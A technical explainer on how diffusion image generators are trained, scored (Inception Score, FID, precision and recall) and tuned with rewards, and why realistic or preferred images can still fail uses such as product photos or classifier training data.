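# Why generated images can fail the purpose they are made for, and why generative models are aligned to preferences

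## How image generators are trained and judged

An image generator is a computer program that makes new pictures, usually from a short written description called a prompt. Engineers train it on a large collection of captioned pictures, and it learns to produce pictures that resemble them. The dominant design is the diffusion model (Liu, Shao and colleagues, *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, 2024), which turns random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's 4 November announcement, *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) gave a figure of more than 3 billion, though the later count also includes Codex, the company's coding tool.

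Most people who ask for a picture want to use it for something. Suppose an online shop sells red cups in sets of three, and the owner types "three red cups on a wooden table" to get a picture for the product page. The generator might return four cups, or three cups with one of them orange, or three red cups that fill the frame and leave no room for the price. The shop can't use any of these pictures, even though each one looks like a real photograph.

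### Learning to remove noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training recipe on which later systems build. One round of it goes like this:

1. Take a real image $x_0$ from the training set.
2. Pick a noise level $t$ at random, from 1 to 1,000.
3. Mix the image with random noise $\epsilon$ in the proportion that $t$ dictates. At level 1 the image is almost untouched, and at level 1,000 almost nothing of it survives.
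4. Feed the mixture to a neural network, which estimates the noise that went in.
5. Adjust the network so that the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise shrinks.

In one formula, training minimises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t\right)\right\|^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate, $\bar\alpha_t$ fixes how much of the image remains at level $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, noise levels and noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats until it reaches level zero. During training, though, nobody inspects a finished generated picture. The network only ever practises on real ones that somebody has spoiled with noise.

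Although the formula above contains no probability, lowering its value roughly raises the model's likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to real data. Calculating the likelihood exactly would mean adding up every path by which noise could turn into a given image, and the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains that this sum is intractable. Engineers therefore maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log of the likelihood. The bound splits into one main term per noise level. Because the noise is Gaussian, each of these terms is a squared error like the one above, multiplied by a weight.

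Ho and colleagues then dropped the weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, training on the true bound gave the better likelihood, at most 3.70 bits per colour value against 3.75 (lower is better). But the unweighted version produced much better-looking pictures, with an FID (a distance from real images, defined below) of 3.17 against 13.51. They found that most of the bits their models used to encode an image described details that no viewer can perceive. Dropping the weights makes training focus less on removing faint noise and more on the harder task of denoising very noisy images.

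The reweighted loss departs from likelihood less than it seems to, according to Kingma and Gao (2023). *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* shows that every commonly used diffusion loss is a weighted sum of likelihood bounds over the noise levels. If the weight never falls as the noise grows, the loss is exactly the bound for images with some noise added. This condition holds for flow matching, a popular relative of the recipe above, but not for the original noise-prediction loss with its usual noise schedule. *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (2025) reports that the reweighted loss is still widely used because it gives better perceptual quality. So researchers adjusted the objective to favour appearance from the start. That adjustment improves images whatever they are for, but it doesn't particularly help a model draw the right number of cups.

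### Following a prompt

The procedure so far produces a plausible picture but gives no control over what it shows. Engineers tie pictures to words through conditioning. During training, they give the network the caption along with the noisy image, and it learns to estimate the noise given both. When someone later requests a picture, the prompt takes the caption's place at every denoising step.

Most systems then strengthen the prompt's pull with classifier-free guidance, which comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Their change to training takes one line of code: blank out the condition for a random share of the training images. (Blanking 10 or 20 per cent worked about equally well, and 50 per cent worked worse.) The network thereby learns to denoise both with a condition and without one. They used class labels such as "malamute" as conditions; for text,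 as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains, an empty caption does the same job. At each step of generation the program runs the network twice and combines the results:

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image and $c$ is the prompt. Setting $w=0$ gives plain conditioning. A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference the prompt makes to the estimate, so the picture moves further towards "three red cups" and away from what the model would produce without a prompt. Guidance doubles the number of network runs and reduces the variety of the results. Ho and Salimans noticed that strongly guided pictures have saturated colours.

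### The usual scores

Likelihood is the best-known measure of a generative model, but it has weaknesses as a test of pictures even apart from the CIFAR-10 result. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) point out in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* that likelihood depends heavily on assumptions about noise in the data and that single samples can dominate it. Researchers therefore turned to scores computed from the pictures alone.

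*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) introduced the Inception Score to capture what it calls "objectness". It relies on Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. The score is high if Inception is confident about each generated picture and if its answers vary across the whole set:

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right)$$

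where $p(y|x)$ is the spread of class probabilities for one picture, $p(y)$ is the average spread over all of them, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the one is from the other. The score runs from 1 to 1,000, and no real picture enters into it. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show what can go wrong with a toy example. If the real data come from two overlapping bell curves, the generator with the best possible score puts everything at plus and minus infinity, and the real data score lower. They also ran Inception on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are things like cats, ships and trucks, and found "milk can" and "threshing machine" among its ten commonest answers.

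Heusel and colleagues wanted a score that does use real pictures, since they took the aim of a generator to be data that match the observed data. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, runs a set of real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception and keeps the values from a late layer of the network, its features, rather than the class labels. Each set then boils down to a mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $C$, and

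$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m_g-m_r\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(C_g+C_r-2\,(C_gC_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

with $g$ for generated and $r$ for real. Lower means more alike. When Heusel and colleagues added blur, noise, swirls or black rectangles to photographs of faces, FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score often wandered or stayed flat. FID has well-known faults of its own. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) collects several, among them that it underrates diffusion models on face photographs compared with human viewers. It is nonetheless still the dominant measure, according to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026).

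A single score can't distinguish a generator that makes bad pictures from one that makes too few kinds of good ones. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed measuring precision and recall separately, and *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) gave a simpler way to compute them. The simpler method represents 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images as points in a feature space, then draws a sphere around each point that reaches its third-nearest neighbour in the same set. The spheres around the real images mark out the region of realistic pictures. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside this region, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region covered by the generated images' spheres.

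They tried this on four settings of StyleGAN, an older face generator. FID scored a setting that produced good, fairly varied faces about the same as one that produced nearly all low-quality faces, because the second had more variety. They note that the right balance between quality and variety depends on the application, but find it hard to think of one that would favour the low-quality faces.

Guidance makes the disagreement between scores easy to see. These are Ho and Salimans's results for 128-pixel ImageNet pictures, with 256 denoising steps:

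| Guidance $w$ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
| 1.0 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
| 4.0 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

The best setting is 0.3 by FID and 4.0 by Inception Score. The shop owner needs only one picture, so lost variety matters little, but it would be a serious problem if the pictures were used to train a program to recognise cups. Ho and Salimans warn about applications where parts of the data are already scarce.

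*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) finds the same conflict in text-to-image models. More guidance improves each picture's match to its prompt and its score on ImageReward, a network that predicts human ratings, but makes FID worse. The higher ImageReward scores may partly reflect colour rather than quality. *Guidance Matters* (2026) argues that such networks give higher scores to bright colours, which strong guidance produces anyway.

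None of these measures takes the intended use as an input. Likelihood is computed from a model and real images, the Inception Score from generated images, and FID and precision and recall from sets of both real and generated images. An evaluator could account for the use indirectly by choosing photographs from successful shop pages as the real images. But FID measures a whole distribution and, as *Too Vivid to Be Real?* (2026) notes, needs a large number of samples, so it can't be used to accept or reject the single picture that goes on the page.

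Barratt and Sharma recount an older argument that researchers should test generative models directly on the application they have in mind. They reply that the exact application gets harder to pin down as generators become parts of larger systems, so general scores remain necessary. Both points seem right, and researchers now report several kinds of score together. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026), for example, reports FID on 10,000 captioned photographs, scores from learned predictors of human preference, and results on DPG-Bench, in which a second model answers yes-or-no questions about whether each picture shows what its prompt describes. A test of that kind could catch the fourth cup, but it would miss the lack of room for the price unless the owner had asked for that room in the prompt.

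### Rewards

A reward function is any rule that gives an image and its prompt a number to maximise. For the shop, it might be a program that finds the cups in a picture and gives one point if there are exactly three and all are red. Many aims are hard to write by hand as a rule. In those cases, researchers collect human judgements, often choices between two pictures for the same prompt, and train a network called a reward model to predict them. ImageReward is one example.

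The simplest way to use a reward is to generate several pictures and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the generator unchanged. In fine-tuning, engineers take the base model, the generator already trained on its data, and train it further to make high-scoring pictures more likely. They commonly add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from the base model's. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, describe the reward as an extra objective added to the original one, and warn of reward hacking, in which training raises the score by exploiting a quirk in the reward without improving the pictures.

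Training with a reward can take an image's purpose into account, but only if the reward measures how well the image serves that purpose. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* shows how to tune a finished generator directly on Fréchet distances, which brings its images closer to real photographs regardless of what people want them for. This tuning is also open to a form of reward hacking. *AdvFD* (2026) reports that the generator can over-optimise the features that the distance uses while improving much more slowly on features from other networks.

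### What "alignment" means here

Researchers call this kind of tuning alignment, a word they use in several senses. In the phrase "text-image alignment", it means prompt fidelity, or how fully an image shows what its prompt describes. Elsewhere it means producing images that people prefer. Sometimes it means safety or values, such as keeping a model from producing gore or stereotypes. Lamba and colleagues define alignment to include all of these, with safety as a subset.

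The senses of alignment can conflict. A generator that refuses a request for a violent image is safer but less faithful to the prompt. If a prompt asks for three cups, most viewers may still prefer a lovely picture of four to a dull picture of three. Lamba and colleagues also list realism among the qualities that people prefer, so a model that has only improved in general can count as better aligned.

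Some purposes fit none of these senses well. A picture made to train a classifier may never have a human viewer, and it doesn't matter whether anyone likes it. Preference alignment therefore has to mean, more broadly, tuning or steering a model towards outputs that people rank higher or that better meet a stated goal, even if those outputs match the training data less closely.

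## Why a more realistic model need not be a more useful one

The usual scores leave out an image's purpose, and we can't rely on a model that fits the data better to serve people better. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows with a few lines of arithmetic that likelihood and the look of the samples are largely independent for data with as many dimensions as images have.

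### A model that produces 99 per cent noise

Suppose $p$ is an excellent image model and $q$ produces white noise, like an untuned television. Now build a third model that draws each picture from $p$ with probability 1 per cent and from $q$ with probability 99 per cent:

$$m(x)=0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)$$

As a picture generator this is nearly worthless. Its likelihood, however, is almost as good as that of $p$. The noise term is never negative, so dropping it can only make the total smaller, and

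$$\log m(x)\;\ge\;\log\big(0.01\,p(x)\big)=\log p(x)-\log 100$$

The mixture therefore loses at most $\log 100\approx 4.61$ nats on any image. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Theis and colleagues credit this argument to van den Oord and Dambre.

A loss of 4.61 nats is very small when spread over an image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, so the loss is 0.0015 nats (about 0.002 bits) per number. The likelihood gap between the two versions of Ho and colleagues' diffusion model was more than twenty times as large. For a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the total loss is still 4.61 nats, which is less than two millionths of a nat per number.

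If 99 per cent of a model's output were rubbish, its likelihood could still be only slightly lower than if none of it were.

*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for the images with the highest likelihood under trained diffusion models. The search found blurry pictures and unnatural cartoons, although the training sets contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and more blur raised it further. In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) uses a coin example to explain why the most probable outcome can look unrealistic. If a program simulates a long run of tosses of a very slightly biased coin, the single most probable sequence is the one where every toss lands on the favoured side, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a bug in the program.

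### A model that stores its training pictures

The reverse failure, realistic samples with very poor likelihood on new photographs, is just as easy to construct. Suppose a program stores its training photographs and returns one at random, with noise too faint to see. Every sample looks real, but the program puts nearly all its probability right next to the stored photographs, leaving very little for new ones.

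Such a program should also do extremely well on FID, precision and recall. But the shop owner who asks it for three red cups gets a picture of somebody else's cups. Theis and colleagues add that these stored pictures could replace the noise in the earlier mixture. The resulting model would produce realistic samples at least 99 per cent of the time and have a likelihood within 4.61 nats of the best.

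This is close to real practice, because the engineers who train diffusion models don't want them to reach the exact optimum of their training objective. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, point out that a diffusion model with zero training loss is bound to reproduce its training images. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) likewise describes the exact optimum as essentially retrieval of the nearest training image. Real models avoid this partly because training stops early. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey faces. Good pictures appeared after about 100,000 steps whatever the size of the set, while copying began later, after a number of steps proportional to the number of training images. With enough data, the model makes good new faces for a long stretch of training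 before it starts to copy.

### Why the noisy model can still classify

It would be tempting to conclude that likelihood is simply a bad measure. Theis and colleagues resist this, because the noisy mixture is still useful for some jobs. Suppose each half of the mixture also comes with a rule for labelling pictures, and someone shows it a photograph of a cat. The mixture weighs the two rules by how likely each half was to have produced that photograph. The good half gets the weight

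$$\alpha=\sigma\big(\ln p(x)-\ln q(x)-\ln 99\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a real photograph, $\ln p(x)$ can exceed $\ln q(x)$ by thousands, so subtracting $\ln 99\approx 4.6$ changes nothing, and $\alpha$ is very nearly 1. The mixture labels the cat as well as the good model would alone. The same holds for removing noise from a photograph or filling in a missing patch.

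The store of photographs gives better-looking pictures but the noisy mixture gives better labels, so which model is better depends on the job. Theis and colleagues conclude that training and evaluation should match the target application, and that success in one application is weak evidence of success in another. They accept judging by eye when the goal is to make images. That was reasonable in 2015, but people now generate images for product pages, medical teaching and training data for other programs, and a viewer who doesn't know what a picture is for can't tell whether it is suitable.

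Li and Malik (2018) addressed the same confusion in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, arguing that the field had drifted, largely unnoticed, from learning the data distribution to making pleasing images. Older models trained by likelihood could not ignore any of their training examples, so better-looking samples were a fair sign that the model had learned the data. GANs, the dominant image generators of the time, could leave out whole kinds of picture and still produce good-looking samples.

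These constructions are contrived. They prove that a more realistic model can fail to be more useful, but not how often this happens. Theis and colleagues themselves mention an earlier experiment in which models with better likelihood also fooled human observers more often, though it used small image patches and models trained with the same objective.

### A perfect copy of the data

A second argument assumes that training succeeds completely, so that for every prompt the model's pictures have exactly the same distribution as the real pictures with that caption. Among real photographs captioned "three red cups on a wooden table", many leave no room for a price, and a few have sloppy captions and show four cups. If, to take an invented figure, 30 per cent of the photographs would suit the shop's page, then 30 per cent of the model's pictures will suit it too.

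Better training can't raise that number. A model that produced suitable pictures 40 per cent of the time would match the data less closely, and in principle it should score worse on a measure like FID. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that most people who use diffusion models care about some later objective rather than likelihood.

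Engineers often train a fast generator, which needs only a few denoising steps, to copy a slow one. Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues (2026) observe in *DualHeads* that the copy also inherits the slow model's failures and may still misspell words or miscount objects.

### Changing the target

If the data's own rate of suitable pictures is too low, the model needs a different target. The standard choice is the distribution $p$ that maximises

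$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[r(x,c)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}\big)$$

for each prompt $c$. Here $r$ is the reward, $p_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's distribution, and $\beta$ is the price of each nat of departure from it. Without the second term, the best strategy is to produce only the highest-scoring output, over and over. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They were writing about language models, but the argument applies to any generator.

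The solution is

$$p^*(x|c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{base}}(x|c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(c)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Researchers call this the reward-tilted distribution. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, gives a short proof, which goes as follows in the notation used here:

1. Rearranging the formula for $p^*$ gives $\log\frac{p^*}{p_{\text{base}}}=\frac{r}{\beta}-\log Z$.
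2. The KL distance is an average of log ratios, so $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|p_{\text{base}})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|p^*)+\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\log Z$.
3. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reward and leaves $\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|p^*)$.
4. The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The KL distance is never negative and equals zero only when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique best choice.

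Back to the cups. Give a picture a reward of 1 if it suits the page and 0 if it doesn't. The tilt multiplies the weight of every suitable picture by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the others alone, so the share of suitable pictures becomes

$$\frac{0.3\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.3\,e^{1/\beta}+0.7}$$

With $\beta=0.5$ the multiplier is about 7.39, and the share is $2.22/2.92$, or 76 per cent. Other values of $\beta$ give:

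| $\beta$ | Suitable pictures | KL distance from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| no reward | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 1.00 |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 1.20 |

The final gain, from 76 to 96 per cent, changes the model more than the earlier gain from 30 to 76 per cent did.

The tilt also leaves the relative probabilities of the suitable pictures unchanged. If one in ten of them was blurred before the tilt, one in ten is blurred after it. At $\beta=0.25$, the shop gets more than three times as many suitable pictures, but they are no more realistic than before.

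The owner could get the same result without any tuning by generating four pictures and keeping a suitable one. All four fail with probability $0.7^4$, or 24 per cent, so this works 76 per cent of the time, and generating nine pictures raises that to 96 per cent. With a yes-or-no reward, picking the best gives a distribution of exactly the same form as tuning does, because it also leaves the relative odds among suitable pictures unchanged. This is not true for graded rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible outputs in which picking the best of $n$ stays well short of the optimal trade-off until $n$ reaches about 50. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$ as an upper bound on how far this method moves from the base model. For four pictures the formula gives 0.64 nats, while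 the true distance in the cup example is 0.45.

Because the tilt multiplies the base model's probabilities, an outcome with probability zero stays at zero, however large the reward. Very rare outcomes also stay rare. If one picture in a million suits the purpose, $\beta=0.25$ raises that to about 55 in a million. Reweighting samples also becomes unreliable here. Lu notes that when the base model rarely produces high-reward outputs, almost all the weight lands on a few samples. Rewards work well for making a model do more often what it already does sometimes, but it needs new data to do something it never does.

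Real tuning only approximates $p^*$. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that a naive way of steering the denoising process does not produce the tilted distribution unless the starting noise and the finished image are independent. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that aggressive tuning often leaves a model that makes few kinds of picture and differs greatly from the original. They attribute this to the usual KL penalty, which constrains the denoising steps directly but the finished pictures only indirectly. With a penalty on the distribution of finished pictures instead, they matched the usual method's best rewards with up to 29 per cent more diversity.

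### Telling alignment from better quality

A higher reward doesn't prove that a model is aligned to a purpose, because a model that has only improved in general can also earn one. This report's own working test can separate the two cases: a change is a quality improvement if it helps every use of the images, and alignment if it helps some uses and harms others.

Repairing smeared faces counts as quality improvement, because it's hard to think of anyone who wanted them smeared. Making the model favour pictures with an empty corner is alignment, because it helps the shop but harms someone who needs cups in every position to train a program that recognises them. Strong classifier-free guidance also counts as alignment by this test, even though it uses no reward, because it reduces the variety that some users need.

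The test's result is less comfortable for counting. If a prompt asks for three cups, almost nobody is better off with four, so a model that learns to count has mostly just improved. The tuning counts as alignment only if it also reduces something another user needed, such as variety. An unintended side effect can therefore change the result. That seems acceptable, since the user who needed variety has lost it whether or not anyone intended the loss. A bigger weakness is that nobody can check every use, so in practice the test can only show that a change helped every use somebody tried.

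### Would better prompts or better data be enough?

One objection is that the shop owner should just write a better prompt, and there is good evidence that prompts matter. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image in at least ten attempts, using either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. People with the newer model came closer to the target. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 and found that the change of model alone accounted for 51 per cent of the gain. The other 49 per cent came from people adapting their prompts to the better model. Rewriting the prompts automatically with a language model erased 58 per cent of the improvement.

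The experiment dates from December 2023, and both models are long out of date, but it suggests that anyone who wants more useful pictures should try changing the prompt first. However, a prompt only chooses among the distributions that the model learned from its captions. If the owner adds "with empty space on the left", a model that matches its data perfectly will leave the space as often as pictures with that caption do. Some goals never appear in captions. Black and colleagues give the example of a small file size, which they say no prompt can control.

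Lu's notes use Bayes' rule to show that generating from a prompt is itself a reward tilt, with $\beta=1$ and a reward equal to the log probability of the prompt given the image. A prompt therefore works like a reward supplied by the captions, and a separate reward is for cases where the captions don't supply one.

The other half of the objection is that if only 30 per cent of the training pictures suit the purpose, an engineer could train on those alone. This can work, and better captions are a serious alternative to rewards where the problem is miscounting. But choosing data by purpose already changes the target, and keeping only the suitable pictures gives the last row of the table above, where $\beta$ approaches zero. Black and colleagues note a similar equivalence in tuning. If the reward only records whether a picture passes a threshold, one standard method amounts to repeatedly filtering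 the model's own pictures and training on those that pass. The objection therefore shows that reinforcement learning is not the only way to align a generator. Someone still has to decide which pictures are suitable, however, and by the test above the result is alignment whenever that choice leaves other users worse off.

### Is preference just quality, measured well?

A sceptic could also say that FID and likelihood are poor measures of quality and human judgement is a good one, so training on preferences just makes better pictures. Some results fit this view. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), from the company Arena Intelligence, describes tuning the generator Flux2dev on a mixture of rewards. The tuned model scored 69 Elo points above its base on the company's public leaderboard, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about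 60 per cent of comparisons between the two. The prompts weren't tied to any one purpose, so much of the gain could well come from better general quality.

The same work assumes that no single reward captures all of human preference. Its training combines a learned preference score with explicit checks on faithfulness to the prompt and other properties, partly to guard against reward hacking. *Lens* (2026), on the training of another text-to-image model, lists beauty, correct objects, spatial arrangement, legible text and safety among the things a useful reward should cover. The sceptic can still reply that quality has several parts, but somebody has to decide how much each part counts, and a shop and an art magazine would decide differently.

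Disagreement between people is better evidence. Korbak and colleagues cite two language-model projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68 per cent of the time in one and 72 per cent in the other, and they doubt that a reward can have a single ground truth. Carelessness surely explains some of that disagreement. But Liu and colleagues describe human preferences as diverse, changing and often in conflict, and more careful annotation wouldn't remove those differences.

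Even when quality means only realism, someone has to choose what to compare images against before a realism score means anything. As Theis puts it in the later paper, an image is realistic only relative to some distribution. A scanned handwritten digit, for example, is realistic as a handwritten digit but not as a natural photograph.

The sceptic is probably right about part of what preference training achieves, but a leaderboard can't show how large that part is, because its voters use the pictures only to compare two and pick one.

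## Images made to train a classifier

Some pictures are generated to train a classifier, and no one ever looks at them. An engineer who wants a program to recognise cups needs thousands of labelled photographs, which are expensive to collect. A generator can supply pictures that are already labelled, because the label was in the prompt. Only the finished program's performance on real photographs matters, so it is unusually easy to measure whether the generated pictures serve their purpose. The engineer can train one classifier on generated pictures and another on real ones, then compare how well they handle real photographs.

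Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, did this with the whole of ImageNet. They replaced every training photograph with a generated picture of the same class, trained a standard classifier called ResNet-50 on the result, and tested it on real photographs. The accuracy it reaches is the Classification Accuracy Score. Top-1 accuracy counts only the classifier's best guess, and top-5 accuracy accepts the right answer anywhere among its five best guesses. They compared BigGAN-deep, then a leading GAN, with VQ-VAE-2, a model that learns by raising a bound on likelihood. For pictures of 256 by 256 pixels they found:

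| Training pictures | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) | Top-5 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.47 | 331.83 | 91.47% | 73.09% |
| BigGAN-deep | 11.78 | 109.39 | 65.92% | 42.65% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 38.05 | 43.44 | 77.59% | 54.83% |

BigGAN-deep wins easily on both of the usual scores, and its pictures produce a much worse classifier. The same thing happened at 128 by 128 pixels, where another likelihood-based model had an FID of 46.05 against BigGAN-deep's 4.22 but gave 77.33 per cent top-5 accuracy against 64.44. Relative to real photographs, BigGAN-deep at the larger size loses 27.9 per cent of top-5 accuracy and 41.6 per cent of top-1 accuracy. (The paper's abstract has these two figures the wrong way round.)

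A high Classification Accuracy Score wouldn't prove that a generator is good at anything else. Ravuri and Vinyals note that a model that memorises its training set would match the real data exactly. A mixture of true pictures and obvious noise, like the one in the previous section, could also match it.

### What the classifier was missing

BigGAN-deep turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and its users can redraw any number that falls outside a chosen range. A narrow range gives better-looking pictures that resemble one another more. Ravuri and Vinyals varied this one setting, called truncation, and trained a new classifier each time:

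| Truncation | FID | Inception Score | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (least variety) | 20.75 | 339.06 | 13.24% |
| 0.5 | 14.37 | 316.31 | 32.88% |
| 1.0 | 7.42 | 214.64 | 62.97% |
| 1.5 | 11.78 | 109.39 | 65.92% |
| 2.0 (most variety) | 28.67 | 49.54 | 64.37% |

At the narrowest setting, the pictures have a higher Inception Score than real photographs, but the classifier trained on them is nearly useless. The Inception Score doesn't measure variety within a class, so a generator that made one perfect picture for each of the 1,000 classes and repeated it forever would get the maximum score. The training set would contain only one balloon, so a classifier couldn't learn which of its features other balloons share.

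FID reflects lost variety only roughly. Across the truncation settings, its correlation with top-1 accuracy was 0.16. It also worsens with differences that hardly matter for training a classifier. VQ-VAE-2 can compress a real photograph and rebuild it almost unchanged, yet a training set of these rebuilt photographs had an FID of 8.69, worse than BigGAN-deep's best. A classifier trained on them still reached 89.46 per cent top-5 accuracy, against 62.97 for BigGAN-deep at its best FID.

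The failures also varied widely between classes. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's pictures recognised none of the real test photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. For six other classes, including red foxes and strawberries, it did slightly better than one trained on real data. Scores averaged over the whole set of pictures don't show these differences, and nobody had reported them before.

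Most engineers already have some real photographs and would add generated ones to them, which changes what the generated pictures need to be like. Ravuri and Vinyals used generated pictures to enlarge the real training set by 25, 50 or 100 per cent. The best result came from BigGAN-deep at low truncation, which improved a top-5 accuracy of 92.97 per cent by roughly 0.2 per cent. Adding other generated pictures made the classifier worse. The low-truncation pictures had the least variety and were the worst replacement for real data, but they were the most useful addition to it. A plausible reason is that the real photographs already provide the variety, so the quality of each added picture matters more.

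### Do better-looking generators make better training data?

BigGAN-deep and VQ-VAE-2 were trained on ImageNet itself. Since then, most work has moved to text-to-image models trained on captioned pictures from the web, which let an engineer generate pictures of a class by typing its name. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) made synthetic versions of ImageNet in 54 ways, with 1.3 million pictures each, and measured the recognisability and diversity of each set. Recognisability is how well a strong classifier trained on real photographs can name the pictures. Diversity is how much the pictures within a class vary in that classifier's features.

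Raising classifier-free guidance makes generated images more recognisable but less diverse. For Stable Diffusion with class names as prompts, raising the guidance from 1.5 to 7.5 increased recognisability from 0.50 to 0.78 and cut diversity from 0.78 to 0.54. A classifier trained on the images became less accurate on real photographs, with top-1 accuracy falling from 48.10 to 31.21 per cent. FID also got worse, in line with the drop in accuracy, but it was misleading for comparing generators. With captions as prompts and a guidance of 1.5, Google's Imagen had a worse FID than Stable Diffusion (4.55 against 2.40) but gave higher accuracy (61.51 against 54.66 per cent).

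One might still expect each new generation of models to help. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested thirteen openly available models released between 2022 and August 2025. For each they generated 500 pictures of each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt, and trained a ResNet-50. They tested it both on real photographs and on fresh pictures from the same generator. Some of the results are:

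| Training pictures | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | n/a | 73.0% | n/a |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
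| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline is large, though not perfectly steady. The last column helps explain it. A classifier trained on images from Qwen-Image accurately classifies more of them, because that model's pictures of different classes are easy to tell apart. Newer models tend to put the object in the centre, in plain view, against a blurred or empty background. Real photographs include half-hidden objects and odd angles, which the classifier has never seen. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found the decline when they trained programs to locate objects or trace their outlines. With class-name prompts, the models with the best scores for prompt fidelity were generally the worst sources of training data.

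The generators get fine texture wrong, as well as producing too little variety. One classifier was trained on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture, and another was limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The gap between generated and real training data narrowed for the depth maps and widened for the patches. The component that most of these generators use to compress images may cause part of the texture problem. Passing real photographs through it lowered overall accuracy by only about three points, but lowered accuracy on fine detail alone from 51.6 to around 37 per cent.

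An independent test with 100 classes, described below, supports the trend but shows a much smaller drop, from 59.24 per cent accuracy with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 52.8 per cent with the newer Stable Diffusion XL. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also ran all the standard models at a guidance of 2.0. Fan and colleagues had found that the best setting differed between models, so some of the newer ones may have run at a poor setting for this job.

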